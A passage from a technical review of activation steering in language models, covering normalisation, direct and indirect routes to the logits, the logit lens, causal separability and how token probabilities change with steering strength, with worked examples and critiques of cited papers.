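They then compared methods that give the activation the same cosine with the steering direction but different lengths. One method chooses α separately for each token to reach the target cosine and lets the length grow. For an activation that starts perpendicular to v, the length grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − cos²θ′), which is 1.05 for a cosine of 0.3 and 1.40 for 0.7. Another method, Spherical Steering, reaches the same cosine but keeps the original length. At high cosines, Spherical Steering raised perplexity much more than the first method and lost more accuracy on general-knowledge questions.

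To isolate the effect of length, they kept the cosine at 0.7 and multiplied the length by 1.2. Perplexity fell by a factor of about 1.8, while the measures of truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths they tried. They suggest that a strong steering component leaves less of a fixed-length vector for everything else, and that extra length leaves more. They didn't test this explanation, and it can't be complete, since scaling the whole vector leaves every component's share the same. The weaker influence of later layers may also contribute. The largest factor they tried was 1.2, so the best value may be higher. With a fixed α, however, restoring the original length afterwards made very little difference.

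Vu and Nguyen's own method differs from all of these because it rotates within a fixed plane. One axis of the plane, b₁, is the steering direction. The other, b₂, comes from the main way in which the candidate directions differ across layers. The method splits an activation into the part that lies in the plane and the rest, and then moves the part in the plane to a chosen angle φ:

h′ = h_rest + ‖h_plane‖·(cos φ·b₁ + sin φ·b₂)

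Vu and Nguyen apply this to the normalised inputs of attention and the MLP. Applying it just before the final normalisation would leave r unchanged, so h_rest would contribute exactly as much to every logit as before, whereas addition shrinks that contribution whenever it makes the vector longer. But the plane limits how strong the steering can be, because no angle will much change an activation that has only a small component in the plane.

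In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) object that Vu and Nguyen's formula doesn't preserve length, and propose a standard rotation matrix instead. Their algebraic claim appears to be wrong, because the new part in the plane is as long as the old one and still perpendicular to the rest, which leaves the total length unchanged. The formulas do differ in how they use the angle. Vu and Nguyen's formula sets the final angle of the part in the plane, while the rotation matrix turns that part by the given angle. If the part in the plane is (3, 4) and the angle is zero, Vu and Nguyen's formula moves it to (5, 0) and the rotation matrix leaves it at (3, 4), so its length is 5 in both cases.

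Dang and Ngo also steer only in layers where the average positive and negative activations point opposite ways along the steering direction. In their tests on eight models, the text's perplexity stayed below their limit at every angle, whereas Angular Steering often exceeded it, especially in small models. The choice of layers, or the different meaning of the angle, is more likely to explain this difference than preservation of length.

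### When a direction changes one concept and not others

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) work out when an added direction changes one concept and leaves others alone. For example, a vector that makes text more feminine shouldn't also make it more French. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, as do the French "roi" and "reine", while "king" and "roi" differ in language. Gender and language are *causally separable*, meaning that either can vary while the other stays the same. English-to-French and English-to-Russian aren't, because a word can't be changed from English into both French and Russian at once.

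Adding α·v after the final normalisation changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by α·(w_queen − w_king)·v, and those of "roi" against "king" by α·(w_roi − w_king)·v. To change only gender, v therefore needs a positive dot product with the gender difference, w_queen − w_king, and a dot product of zero with the language difference, w_roi − w_king.

Park and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that the row differences for a concept all point in the same direction, so the direction from "king" to "queen" is also the direction from "roi" to "reine". They call this direction the concept's unembedding representation. The direction to add is a different one, the concept's embedding representation, which has a positive dot product with its unembedding representation and a zero dot product with that of every separable concept. Adding it makes "queen" more likely relative to "king"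 but does not change the relative probability of "king" and "roi". *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this property causal selectivity.

It may seem natural to steer with the difference between the rows for "queen" and "king". A small example with d = 2 shows why this can go wrong:

| Token | Row | Logit shift from (1, 0) | Logit shift from (1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
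| "king" | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| "queen" | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| "roi" | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| "reine" | (1.5, 1) | 1.5 | 1 |

The row difference, (1, 0), makes the feminine words more likely, but it also gives each French word an advantage of 0.5 over its English equivalent, because the gender and language differences aren't perpendicular. The vector (1, −0.5) makes the feminine words more likely by the same amount and doesn't affect the choice of language.

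Park and colleagues give a formula for such a vector:

v = Cov(w)⁻¹·(w_queen − w_king)

Cov(w) is the covariance matrix of the rows over the vocabulary. In the example, the formula gives (4, −2), the same direction as (1, −0.5). The formula rests on the assumption that separable concepts are uncorrelated among words picked at random from the vocabulary, so that knowing a word is French reveals little about its gender. More than one formula fits this assumption, and Park and colleagues chose the simplest. The matrix Cov(w)⁻¹ also defines what they call a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles in which separable concepts are perpendicular. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses this inner product to check whether the directions for different languages are separable, and treats values far from zero as a sign that two directions are linked.

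In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Park and colleagues found shared directions for various concepts, and evidence that their inner product reflects how those concepts relate. A post on LessWrong, *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, disputes this evidence on the grounds that the perpendicular directions they observed appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't. Unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so an angle close to 90° doesn't by itself show that the model separates two concepts. The objection doesn't affect the theorem, but it weakens the case that real models meet the theorem's assumptions.

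The distinction between the two kinds of direction also matters when making a steering vector. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, stress that a vector for adding and a vector for measuring are different mathematical objects, even though software stores both as lists of d numbers. Multiplying every normalised final vector by an invertible matrix leaves every logit unchanged if the unembedding rows are adjusted to compensate. Vectors for adding, such as a difference of means, then change in the same way as the activations, while vectors for measuring, such as a classifier's weights, change in the same way as the rows. This may help explain why the difference of means did better than the classifier in Im and Li's multiple-choice tests, although the two vectors also differed in length.

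Park and colleagues' definition of the embedding representation resembles the contrastive recipe. It uses pairs of prompts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," that must differ in the target concept and in nothing else that could affect the next word, so the unintended difference k from the previous section must be zero. They acknowledge that such pairs are hard to find, so they calculate the direction from the unembedding matrix instead.

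The definition also requires the differences from all the pairs to point the same way, but in practice they often don't. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined contrastive vectors for 36 behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose activation differences pointed in similar directions. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

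Even a perfect embedding representation v loses some precision when added before the final normalisation, where steering methods normally add it. The learned weights γ multiply v, so getting the intended shift requires dividing each coordinate of v by the corresponding weight. The rescaling is harder to avoid, because it affects all log-odds, including those for concepts that v should leave alone. If "king" is 20 times as likely as "roi" and the rescaling factor is 0.89, the ratio falls to about 15, even though v has no component that favours French.

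## How a direction added in a middle layer reaches the output

A vector added in a middle layer affects the logits both directly and indirectly. Each later layer adds to the residual stream without replacing what is already there, so the vector is still part of the sum at the final normalisation. Adding the vector after the last layer would have the same direct effect. The vector also affects the logits indirectly by changing the input to every later attention block and MLP, which then add different vectors to the stream than they would without steering.

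If the software adds α·v after layer ℓ of a model with L layers, the final vector becomes

h′(L) = h(L) + α·v + Σ [Δa(k) + Δm(k)]

The sum runs over all layers k after ℓ. Δa(k) is the change in what attention adds at layer k, and Δm(k) is the change in what the MLP adds. These changes build on each other because each layer computes from a stream that already contains the changes from earlier layers.

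A variant of the three-token example shows how different the two routes can be. The final vector is again (−0.5, 2) without steering, but the steering vector is now v = (0, 1), added just before the last MLP. Suppose that this MLP has a single unit, which adds (2, 0) to the stream for every 1 by which the second coordinate exceeds 2. Without steering, the second coordinate is exactly 2 and the unit adds nothing. At α = 1 the coordinate is 3, so the unit adds (2, 0). Leaving out normalisation, the logits change as follows:

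| Token | Unsteered logit | Direct route | Indirect route | Steered logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | 2.5 | +1 | −2 | 1.5 |
| "lovely" | 1.5 | +1 | +2 | 4.5 |
| "okay" | 1.0 | +0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The direct route raises "terrible" and "lovely" equally, so it doesn't change the log-odds between them. Only the MLP's response puts "lovely" ahead. Reversing the vector doesn't reverse this effect. At α = −1, the second coordinate falls to 1, the unit still adds nothing, and "terrible" stays 1 ahead of "lovely".

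### What the logit lens shows about a vector

Researchers often apply the logit lens to a steering vector to see which tokens it favours. The lens computes W·Norm(v), which ranks tokens by w_t·(γ ⊙ v), the same order as their shifts along the direct route. In the example, it would rank "terrible" and "lovely" equally. The calculation leaves out the later layers, so a vector may steer well even if the tokens at the top of its ranking make no sense. Measuring both routes together requires running the model with and without steering and comparing the two final vectors.

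The direct route tends to matter less when the vector is added at an earlier layer, because the stream gets longer from layer to layer while the added vector keeps its length. For example, if α·v is half as long as the stream at the layer where it is added, and the stream is ten times as long by the end, α·v is a twentieth as long as the final vector.

The direct route also stays at one position, so a vector added to just the first few tokens of a prompt can affect predictions at later positions only through attention.

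### Steering after the last layer

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, examined both routes with vectors trained by reinforcement learning instead of contrastive vectors. The training rewarded correct answers to math problems and adjusted only the vector. They trained one vector at a time, for each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then measured average accuracy on six sets of math problems, sampling at T = 1.

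A vector added after the last layer can affect the output only by the direct route. In the Qwen model, such a vector raised accuracy from 14.3% to 29.4%, about half the gain from training the whole model, which reached 43.8%. The logit lens ranked "To" highest for this vector. The cosine between the vector and the token's unembedding row was 0.37, which is large for vectors with 3,584 dimensions.

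Sinii and colleagues also compared token probabilities with and without the vector on 1,000 problems. Although they added the vector at every step, the largest increases were again for "To", mostly at the first token of the response. This is consistent with a log-odds shift having little effect on the probability of very unlikely tokens, since "To" is a natural way to begin a solution but rarely fits in the middle of an equation.

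Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about 75% of the gain from the vector. Most of the vector's benefit therefore came from how the response began, presumably because "To" leads into a worked solution.

The result for Llama was weaker. The last-layer vector raised accuracy from 11.7% to 14.7%, compared with 26.4% after full training, and its highest cosine similarity with any token was 0.12. The vector mainly raised the probability of "Step" at the start of the response. Adding "Step" to the prompt also improved the unsteered model.

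### One layer earlier

A vector added after the second-to-last layer passes through only one more layer, so researchers can test the parts of that layer separately. Sinii and colleagues added the trained vector for Qwen at later points. When they added it after the last layer, which leaves only the direct route, accuracy fell to roughly what the last-layer vector had achieved. When they added it after the last layer's attention but before its MLP, it kept more than half of its original gain. They conclude that the MLP was the main contributor within that layer.

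The rest of the gain came through attention, but very little of it came from changes in the attention weights. An attention head computes these weights from vectors called queries and keys, then uses them to average a third set of vectors, called values. Adding the steering vector to the input for one particular head's values restored the full gain, while adding it to the input for any single head's queries or keys made little difference.

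A short calculation shows why a head can pass the vector on without changing its weights. Let A_j be the weight that the head gives to position j, and let M be the matrix that turns a residual-stream vector into the head's contribution. If the software adds v at every position, and one ignores the normalisation before attention, the head's output is

Σ A_j·M·(h_j + v) = Σ A_j·M·h_j + M·v

The attention weights sum to one, so they drop out of the last term. The head therefore adds the same vector M·v whichever positions it weights most, and adding M·v just before the MLP would give the same result. Sinii and colleagues found that a vector trained at that point performed as well as the original.

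This vector also affected the text more widely than the last-layer vector did. It raised the probability of "To" at the start of the response, but also of "calculations" where "solution" was more likely without steering, and of newlines and Python comment markers. The researchers suggest that such words may keep the model from ending its solution too early.

In Llama, adding the vector after the last layer's attention kept about 70% of its gain, and no single attention head accounted for the rest. As in the other model, a vector trained at that point did as well as the original. So in both models a vector could have its full effect without passing through this attention step, although several Llama heads may have contributed together when the original vector passed through it.

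### Different vectors, similar final shifts

Most of the vectors from earlier layers worked better than the last-layer one. In Qwen, even the first-layer vector reached 35.1%, and the best ones, near the middle, reached about 40%. Sinii and colleagues found that an early vector doesn't simply turn into the later ones as it moves through the network. The shift caused by the layer-14 vector had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the vector trained for layer 15, but only 0.11 with the vector trained for layer 20.

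Yet the shifts became similar by the end of the model. For each vector, the researchers averaged the change in the final residual-stream vector over their data, then compared the averages. Every pair of average shifts had a cosine of at least 0.75, except those involving the last-layer vector, whose shift had a cosine of about 0.21 with the others. At layer 20, the shift from the layer-14 vector was nearly perpendicular to the layer-20 vector, so the remaining seven layers must have turned two very different changes into similar ones. The direct route alone couldn't have done this, because it doesn't change a vector's direction.

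Some of this agreement may arise because every vector was trained with the same reward for the same kind of answer. Vectors trained for unrelated behaviours might agree less. The shift also varied between tokens. In the middle of the network, the shift at a single token often had a cosine similarity of only 0.3 to 0.6 with the average shift, so the later layers' responses depended considerably on the text.

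The indirect route can fail, as it did for vectors for layers 23 and 24. These reached only about 21%, compared with more than 35% for layers 22 and 25. Sinii and colleagues traced the problem to the normalisation at the input to layer 25. When they added the vector just after that step, the gap disappeared. They don't explain why this normalisation was an obstacle.

### Raw embeddings at layer 20

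The directions that produce a behaviour also change with depth. At the first layer, a vector recorded from two prompts is essentially a difference between token embeddings, and Turner and colleagues found that their wedding vector worked there in the largest GPT-2. But at layer 20, the raw embedding difference between "Anger" and "Calm" had little or no effect, while the difference recorded at that layer worked.

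Their method adds vectors at the first few positions of the prompt, so neither vector could directly affect the next token. The difference came from how the later layers responded. By layer 20, the network apparently represents anger in a different direction from the one it started with, and later layers respond to the new direction. Raw embedding differences are also short, which may contribute, but that can't explain why Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with vectors of equal length.

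### What attention passes on

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced the indirect route that a contrastive vector takes when it is added well before the end of the network. They steered three chat models towards and away from refusing requests. Most of their results use the difference-of-means vector, which they added at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 of Qwen 3 8B.

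Researchers treated the network from the steering layer onwards as a set of connections, each carrying the output of one component to the input of a later one. Gemma has 8,790 such connections and Qwen 195,865. The researchers measured the gap between the logit of the token the steered model ranks first and the logit of the token the unsteered model ranks first. They used gradients to estimate how much each connection contributes to the change in this gap. Then they let only the most important connections carry their steered values and reset all the others to their unsteered values.

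About 10% of the connections (8% in Qwen, 10% in Gemma and 11% in Llama) were enough to recover 85% of steering's effect on the gap. The remaining connections recovered almost nothing by themselves. In Gemma and Llama, random sets twice as large as the sufficient ones recovered less than 10% of the effect. The effect therefore passes through a limited part of the network, although 10% of Qwen's connections is still nearly 20,000.

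Cheng and colleagues also used gradient descent to train two other refusal vectors for the same layers in Gemma and Llama. The cosine similarities between the three vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the important connections overlapped by about 90% or more, and a set of connections found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others. This may be because the vectors have enough in common in the coordinates that matter. Setting 85% to 96% of a vector's coordinates to zero preserved most of its effect, and the remaining coordinates overlapped between vectors more than chance would predict.

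To test attention directly, they ran each model twice at every step, on the same text. From the unsteered run they saved the attention weights in every layer, and then forced the steered run to use them. The steered run could still change the values, but not the weights. In other tests they froze the values instead, or subtracted the steering vector from the inputs to particular components. They report the average loss of steering's effect on refusal, over the three models and both directions of steering:

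| Intervention | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Freeze all attention weights | 8.83% |
| Freeze all attention values | 64% |
| Remove only the vector's own contribution to the values | 47% |
| Remove the vector's own contribution to the MLP inputs | 45% |

Steering thus changed what the attention heads moved between positions much more than how they weighted the positions. This agrees with the finding for Qwen's last layer and extends it to a contrastive vector and to many layers at once. The losses don't add up to 100% because the interventions overlap. For example, freezing all the values also removes changes that earlier MLPs and heads made to the stream. Freezing the attention weights leaves one influence of steering in place, because both runs take the words the steered model has already written as input.

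Cheng and colleagues extended the calculation with M·v to include the RMSNorm before attention. Each head's direct response to steering is then a multiple of

M·(γ ⊙ v)

where γ holds the learned weights of that normalisation. The context affects the size of this contribution but not its direction. They call it a steering value vector, and it can be readable when the steering vector isn't. For one of the trained Gemma vectors, the top tokens in the logit lens included the Italian word "disambiguazione" and a garbled "httphttps". For the same vector, the steering value vector of a head in layer 16 gave "prohibition" and "forbidding". The difference-of-means vector for Llama was also unreadable until they looked at what the heads made of it.

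Cheng and colleagues chose these tokens by hand from each head's top 20, so the examples probably look tidier than the full lists. Some heads also counteracted others. For example, one head in Gemma's layer 17 removed harm-related concepts that other heads were adding. The MLPs are the largest gap in this account, because they clearly matter but Cheng and colleagues didn't examine what they compute. The researchers also tested only refusal, and only one steering layer per model.

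### When the logit lens predicts success

Billa asked whether the logit lens can predict where steering will work. The predictor is the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct next token first at a given layer. For each concept, Billa chose one answer as the target, used a difference-of-means vector to steer prompts with other answers towards it, and measured the rise in the target's probability.

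Comparing concepts requires prompts of a similar form. Across tasks as varied as arithmetic, geography and analogies, Billa found a correlation of only 0.18 between steerability and lens accuracy, which could have been due to chance. Billa therefore built 25 families of similarly worded prompts with balanced groups and two possible answers each, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "metal" and "wood". In the 24 families usable for steering, the maximum effect was larger for concepts with a higher peak lens accuracy. The rank correlation ρ, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models.

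In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the continent family had a peak lens accuracy of 0.41, and steering raised the target's probability by up to 0.20. For "ancient" and "modern", both figures were zero. Pairs with two zeros make the correlation look stronger, because a concept that the lens never detects tends to have no steering effect either. Among families with a peak above 0.1, ρ fell to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models.

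Steering at the middle layer failed for the factual concepts. In one test, Billa tried to redirect prompts about London towards Paris. At layer 22 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, steering made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". At layer 13, steering didn't change the continuation. Similarly, in OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, steering worked at layer 13 but not at layer 8. In both models, lens accuracy was zero at the middle layer.

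Lens accuracy and steering effects both rise towards the end of the network, so depth alone could explain their correlation. Across five concepts and all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation was 0.78. The partial correlation controlling for layer number was 0.51, and for geography alone it was no longer statistically significant. This control may still be too weak, because it assumes a steady rise with depth, while lens accuracy stays at zero for most of the network and then climbs steeply.

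### Is the readout additive?

Billa explains the correlation with an approximation. Writing C for the final normalisation followed by the unembedding matrix, and d for the added vector,

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

If this holds, steering works when C(d) gives the target token a high score. The approximation leaves out two things, the first of which is the effect of normalisation. Computing C(d) rescales d to full length, however short it was. If d is perpendicular to h and a tenth as long as h, adding all of C(d) therefore overstates the shift about tenfold. The tokens in C(d) are still in the correct order, which may be enough for a rank correlation.

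More seriously, the formula omits the layers after the steering layer. It covers only the direct route, as if the model computed its next-token probabilities immediately after the steering layer. That is a reasonable simplification at layer 24 of 26, but at layer 13 it leaves out half the network.

Billa's own results suggest that the direct route explains only part of the effect. In three models, the steering effect correlated at 0.73 to 0.84 with the target's score in C(d), and at 0.86 to 0.90 with lens accuracy. If steering only added C(d) to the logits, we would expect the score to be the better predictor. The comparison isn't decisive, because the change in probability also depends on how likely the target was to begin with. For "even" and "odd", lens accuracy reached about 0.27, but steering raised the target's probability by less than 0.01. The target's low score in C(d), where it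 ranked below 13,000th, helps explain this exception.

### Why refusal can be steered from the middle

Refusal doesn't fit well with Billa's conclusion that a difference-of-means vector fails where the model represents a concept but the logit lens can't detect it. The unreadable Llama vector that Cheng and colleagues added at layer 12 was a difference of means, and it worked. Billa also steered refusal successfully in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, from layer 8 of 16 onwards.

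Billa explains the refusal result by noting that the model's activations for harmful and harmless requests were already almost perfectly separable at the middle layer. Separability is a different measure from lens accuracy, and it was also high in the factual tests, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases. In the factual tests, a trained classifier could separate prompts with the target answer from the others more than 93% of the time at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect.

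A more plausible explanation is what the later layers do with the vector. For refusal, they turn a general signal into particular words, and much of the effect disappears if the vector can't influence the attention values or the MLPs. For a fact, later layers may still use words such as "England" in the prompt to look up the answer and add it to the residual stream, regardless of the vector added at layer 13. A vector added after this lookup can compete with the answer directly. None of these papers tests this explanation.

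Billa's use of single-token answers probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because Panickssery and colleagues also shifted the model's choice between single answer letters, using vectors from around layer 13 of 32. Billa's vectors encoded the answer itself, whereas theirs encoded a disposition, such as willingness to accept correction, which the model still had to match to a letter.

How researchers make the vector also matters. Reinforcement learning scores each vector by its effect on the finished text, so it can find a direction that works mainly through the later layers, even when the vector is added at the first layer. The difference-of-means method doesn't account for those layers. Low lens accuracy is therefore a useful warning that steering towards a particular word with a contrastive vector may fail, but it is much weaker evidence against steering a broad behaviour or using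 a trained vector.

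## How the probabilities change as steering gets stronger

As steering gets stronger, a token's probability can rise and then fall, even though its logit keeps rising, because the logits of other tokens may rise faster.

### Why a token's probability can rise and then fall

In the simplest case, the software adds α·v just before the unembedding and there is no final normalisation. Write s_t for w_t·v, the logit shift of token t per unit of α. At T = 1, the log-probability of the token is

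log p(t) = z_t(0) + α·s_t − log Σ exp(z_u(0) + α·s_u)

and its derivative with respect to α is

d log p(t)/dα = s_t − s̄(α), where s̄(α) = Σ p(u)·s_u

Here s̄(α) is the average shift over the vocabulary, weighted by each token's current probability. A token's probability grows as long as its shift is above this average.

The average shift s̄ rises with α because steering moves probability towards tokens with larger shifts. Its rate of increase is the variance of the shifts under the current probabilities, which is positive unless all tokens have the same shift. As α goes from very negative to very positive, s̄ rises from near the smallest shift in the vocabulary to near the largest. A token whose shift lies in between gains probability until s̄ exceeds its shift, and then loses probability. Only the tokens with the largest and smallest shifts never change direction, with the first always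 gaining probability and the second always losing it.

In the three-token example, "terrible", "lovely" and "okay" have shifts of −1, +1 and 0. The logit of "okay" never changes, but its probability does:

| α | "terrible" | "lovely" | "okay" | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.140 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.155 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.140 | +0.40 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.073 | +0.84 |

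At first, the probability of "okay" rises because "terrible" loses more probability than "lovely" gains. At α = 0.5, the average shift reaches zero, which is also the shift of "okay", and the probability of "okay" starts to fall.

The value of α at which "okay" is most likely depends on the context. In the more negative context from before, where the three logits are 5, −1 and 1, the average shift reaches zero at α = 3. The probability of "okay" rises from 0.018 at α = 0 to a peak of 0.155 at that point. In a context that already favours "lovely", the average shift is above zero at α = 0, so the peak for "okay" lies at a negative α and any positive steering makes the word less likely.

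### A simplified model with concepts

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves how these curves behave for difference-of-means vectors in a much simpler model than a transformer. The model has no layers or normalisation. Each context has its own vector, which training can set freely, and the logits are the unembedding matrix times that vector.

The researchers assume that the vocabulary is divided into separate groups of tokens, one for each concept, such as lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. A context contains tokens from only one group, but the next token can come from any group. Token t follows contexts from its own group with probability a_t and all other contexts with a lower probability b_t. The researchers also assume that the model has learned these probabilities perfectly. They acknowledge that real texts mix concepts and that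 abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words. Perfect learning is easier to achieve in this simplified setting. When they trained such a model on a small dataset, its loss came within about 0.0001 of the lowest possible value.

For the steering vector, the positive contexts come from the target group and the negative ones from outside it. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every token, the shifts are

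s_t = log(a_t/b_t) for tokens in the target group

s_t = −f·log(a_t/b_t) for all other tokens

where f is the share of the negative contexts that come from token t's own group. Every target token therefore has a positive shift, and every other token has a shift of zero or less.

If the current context and all the negative contexts are uppercase and the target is lowercase, steering at α = 1 produces exactly the distribution that the model would give after a lowercase context. It multiplies each lowercase token's probability by a_t/b_t, which changes it from b_t to a_t. Each uppercase token's probability changes from a_t to b_t, and the probabilities of the Greek letters stay the same. Beyond α = 1, steering exaggerates the difference between lowercase and uppercase contexts past anything in the training data.

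Under the main theorem, probabilities rise and fall as in the three-token example, and every target token peaks at a higher α than every other token. There may therefore be a range of strengths at which other tokens are already losing probability while many target tokens are still gaining it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest looking for a good steering strength in that range, before the probability concentrates on a few tokens. They also see a case for adjusting α to the prompt, since the peaks move with the context.

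As steering gets stronger, the log-odds of the target concept's tokens, taken as a group against all other tokens, change at a rate equal to the average shift inside the group minus the average shift outside it. This difference is always positive, so the group's total probability rises from zero towards one along a roughly S-shaped curve, which would be exactly logistic if the difference were constant. Most tokens in the group still eventually lose probability to the one with the largest shift.

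If a concept contains none of the most extreme tokens, its probability goes to zero as α becomes very large in either direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write that it returns to its unsteered value, but in their formula the change approaches minus the original probability. The proof supports the formula, and the probability of "okay" also goes to zero in the three-token example.

This is consistent with the theorem by Park and colleagues, which concerns relative probabilities. The ratio of the probability of "king" to that of "roi" can stay the same while both words lose probability to "queen" and "reine".

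### What normalisation does at very high strengths

In the simplified model, the token with the largest shift eventually takes all the probability. In a transformer it doesn't, because the final normalisation keeps the logits from growing without limit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as α grows, the logits of a transformer approach

z = W·Norm(v)

The proof relies on the normalisation inside the network. Every later attention block and MLP takes a normalised vector as input, so it can add only a bounded amount to the stream, while the added vector α·v can be arbitrarily large. At a high enough strength, α·v is much larger than both the original stream and everything the later layers add, and the final normalisation then removes its length. For a large negative α, the logits approach W·Norm(−v).

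This limit does not depend on the prompt. Its formula is the logit lens applied to the steering vector. The lens only roughly predicts the steered probabilities at ordinary strengths, but it becomes exact at extreme ones, whichever layer the vector is added at. This suggests that a vector whose lens ranking is unreadable, like some of the refusal vectors Cheng and colleagues used, would produce nonsense at a large enough α, even if it steers well at moderate strengths.

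With normalisation, the probability of even the token with the largest shift can rise and then fall. In the normalised version of the three-token example, the probability of "lovely" peaks at about 0.89 near α = 6, then falls towards 0.87. The probability of "okay" levels off at 0.11 instead of falling to zero. In the more negative context, the probabilities approach the same values.

### Tests on eleven models

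Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and medicine. For each concept, a separate model, Gemma 3 12B, generated 500 texts that expressed it. In most experiments, the negative texts were 500 passages that the model under test had generated from an empty prompt. The researchers averaged the activations over each text, took the difference between the means of the two sets, and added the resulting vector at every position of the prompt.

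To check the rise and fall, they plotted the probabilities of the eight most probable tokens at α = 200. Most rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. At middle layers, the tokens were usually obviously related to the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy or "cardiovascular" and "clinical" for medicine. The pattern also appeared when they rescaled the vectors, steered only the last position, or used just ten texts of each kind. Choosing tokens by their probability at α = 200 leaves out those that positive steering suppresses, so these plots cover only part of the theorem.

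In the simplified model, the tokens that dominate at high steering strengths are the ones that the contrast between positive and negative texts favours most. This was also true when steering was applied at the final layer. It was generally not true at intermediate layers, probably because steering there affects the output indirectly, through the later layers.

The results for whole concepts were more mixed. For each strength, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and asked Gemma 3 12B whether the concept was present. The share of positive answers mostly followed an S-shaped curve, but there were several exceptions:

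- With some concepts and layers, punctuation such as a hyphen or full stop became the most probable token over a range of strengths, and the text degenerated.
- Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, and the most probable tokens often had nothing to do with the concept.
- Llama 2 behaved less consistently than the other models.
- Concepts such as lying gave less regular curves than joy did.

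Another exception turned out to be a measurement error. The curve for evil in Gemma 3 1B rose, dipped and rose again. At low strengths, the judge wrongly counted words like "cold" and "sad" in the steered text as evil, and giving it more precise instructions removed much of the early rise. For all the curves, the original instructions had the judge count any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a high score is weak evidence that the text was usable.

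### Does steering always make the model worse?

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also derived how steering affects cross-entropy, the average of −log p(t) over the tokens that actually come next in a text. This is the loss that language models are trained to minimise. From the derivative above, steering changes the loss on a single token at the rate s̄(α) − s_t. If the model is perfectly trained, the tokens that actually follow a context have the same frequencies as the model's unsteered probabilities. Their average shift is then s̄(0), so at α = 0 the increases and decreases cancel. What remains for small α is

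increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½·α²·Var(s)

where Var(s) is the variance of the shifts under the unsteered probabilities, averaged over contexts. The loss rises in both directions from α = 0, and doubling a small α roughly quadruples the damage. In the three-token example, the increase is 0.096 at α = 0.5 and 0.397 at α = 1.

The researchers measured the real models' loss on a million tokens of FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and found this U-shape. At high strengths the loss levelled off, as expected when the output no longer depends on the prompt. Steering towards evil also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They conclude that steering necessarily degrades the model's overall performance.

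Any change to a perfectly trained model's probabilities, whether or not it comes from steering, raises the average loss over the training distribution, because the true frequencies give the lowest possible cross-entropy. The loss on a particular text can still fall when its tokens have larger shifts than the average shift under the model's current probabilities, as wedding words do when the vector favours weddings.

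Turner and colleagues found this pattern in the largest GPT-2. They sampled 300,000 web documents, half of which contained words such as "bride" or "honeymoon", and split them into sentences. They then compared the perplexity of the steered and unsteered models. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so a ratio below one means that steering improved the predictions. In one version of the test, they also compared the vector with simply putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence:

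| Sentences | Steering vector | The word "weddings" |
|---|---|---|
| Related to weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Unrelated | 0.994 | 1.132 |

The ratio of 0.875 means that cross-entropy fell by about 0.13. The extra word helped almost as much on wedding sentences but did more harm on other sentences.

The ratio for unrelated sentences is slightly surprising, because the theorem suggests it should be a little above one. But the increases and decreases at α = 0 don't have to cancel here, because GPT-2 isn't perfectly trained and the test cut sentences out of the documents that gave them context. The difference from one is also small enough that it may not mean anything.

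Turner and colleagues then ran both models on 500 of the documents, about 500,000 tokens, and recorded the log-probability each model assigned to each token in the text. For every token that appeared more than 20 times, they averaged the change due to steering. Most of these averages were roughly normally distributed, but the distribution had heavy tails, and the positive tail was clearly heavier. The largest increases were mainly for wedding-related tokens. The largest decreases were much smaller, and the tokens involved had no obvious theme.

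The derivative shows how such an asymmetry can arise. In most contexts wedding words have very little probability, so even large shifts for them barely move the average, and other tokens lose little. But the measurements don't show how much steering raises the probability of wedding words in unrelated text, because they include a token only where it occurred, and words like "bride" occur mostly in passages about weddings.

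In another test, the wedding vector had a negligible effect on how well the same GPT-2 model completed general-knowledge statements. Both this test and the perplexity test used α = 1, so they support only the claim that mild steering can leave unrelated abilities largely intact.

### Loss of quality at high strength

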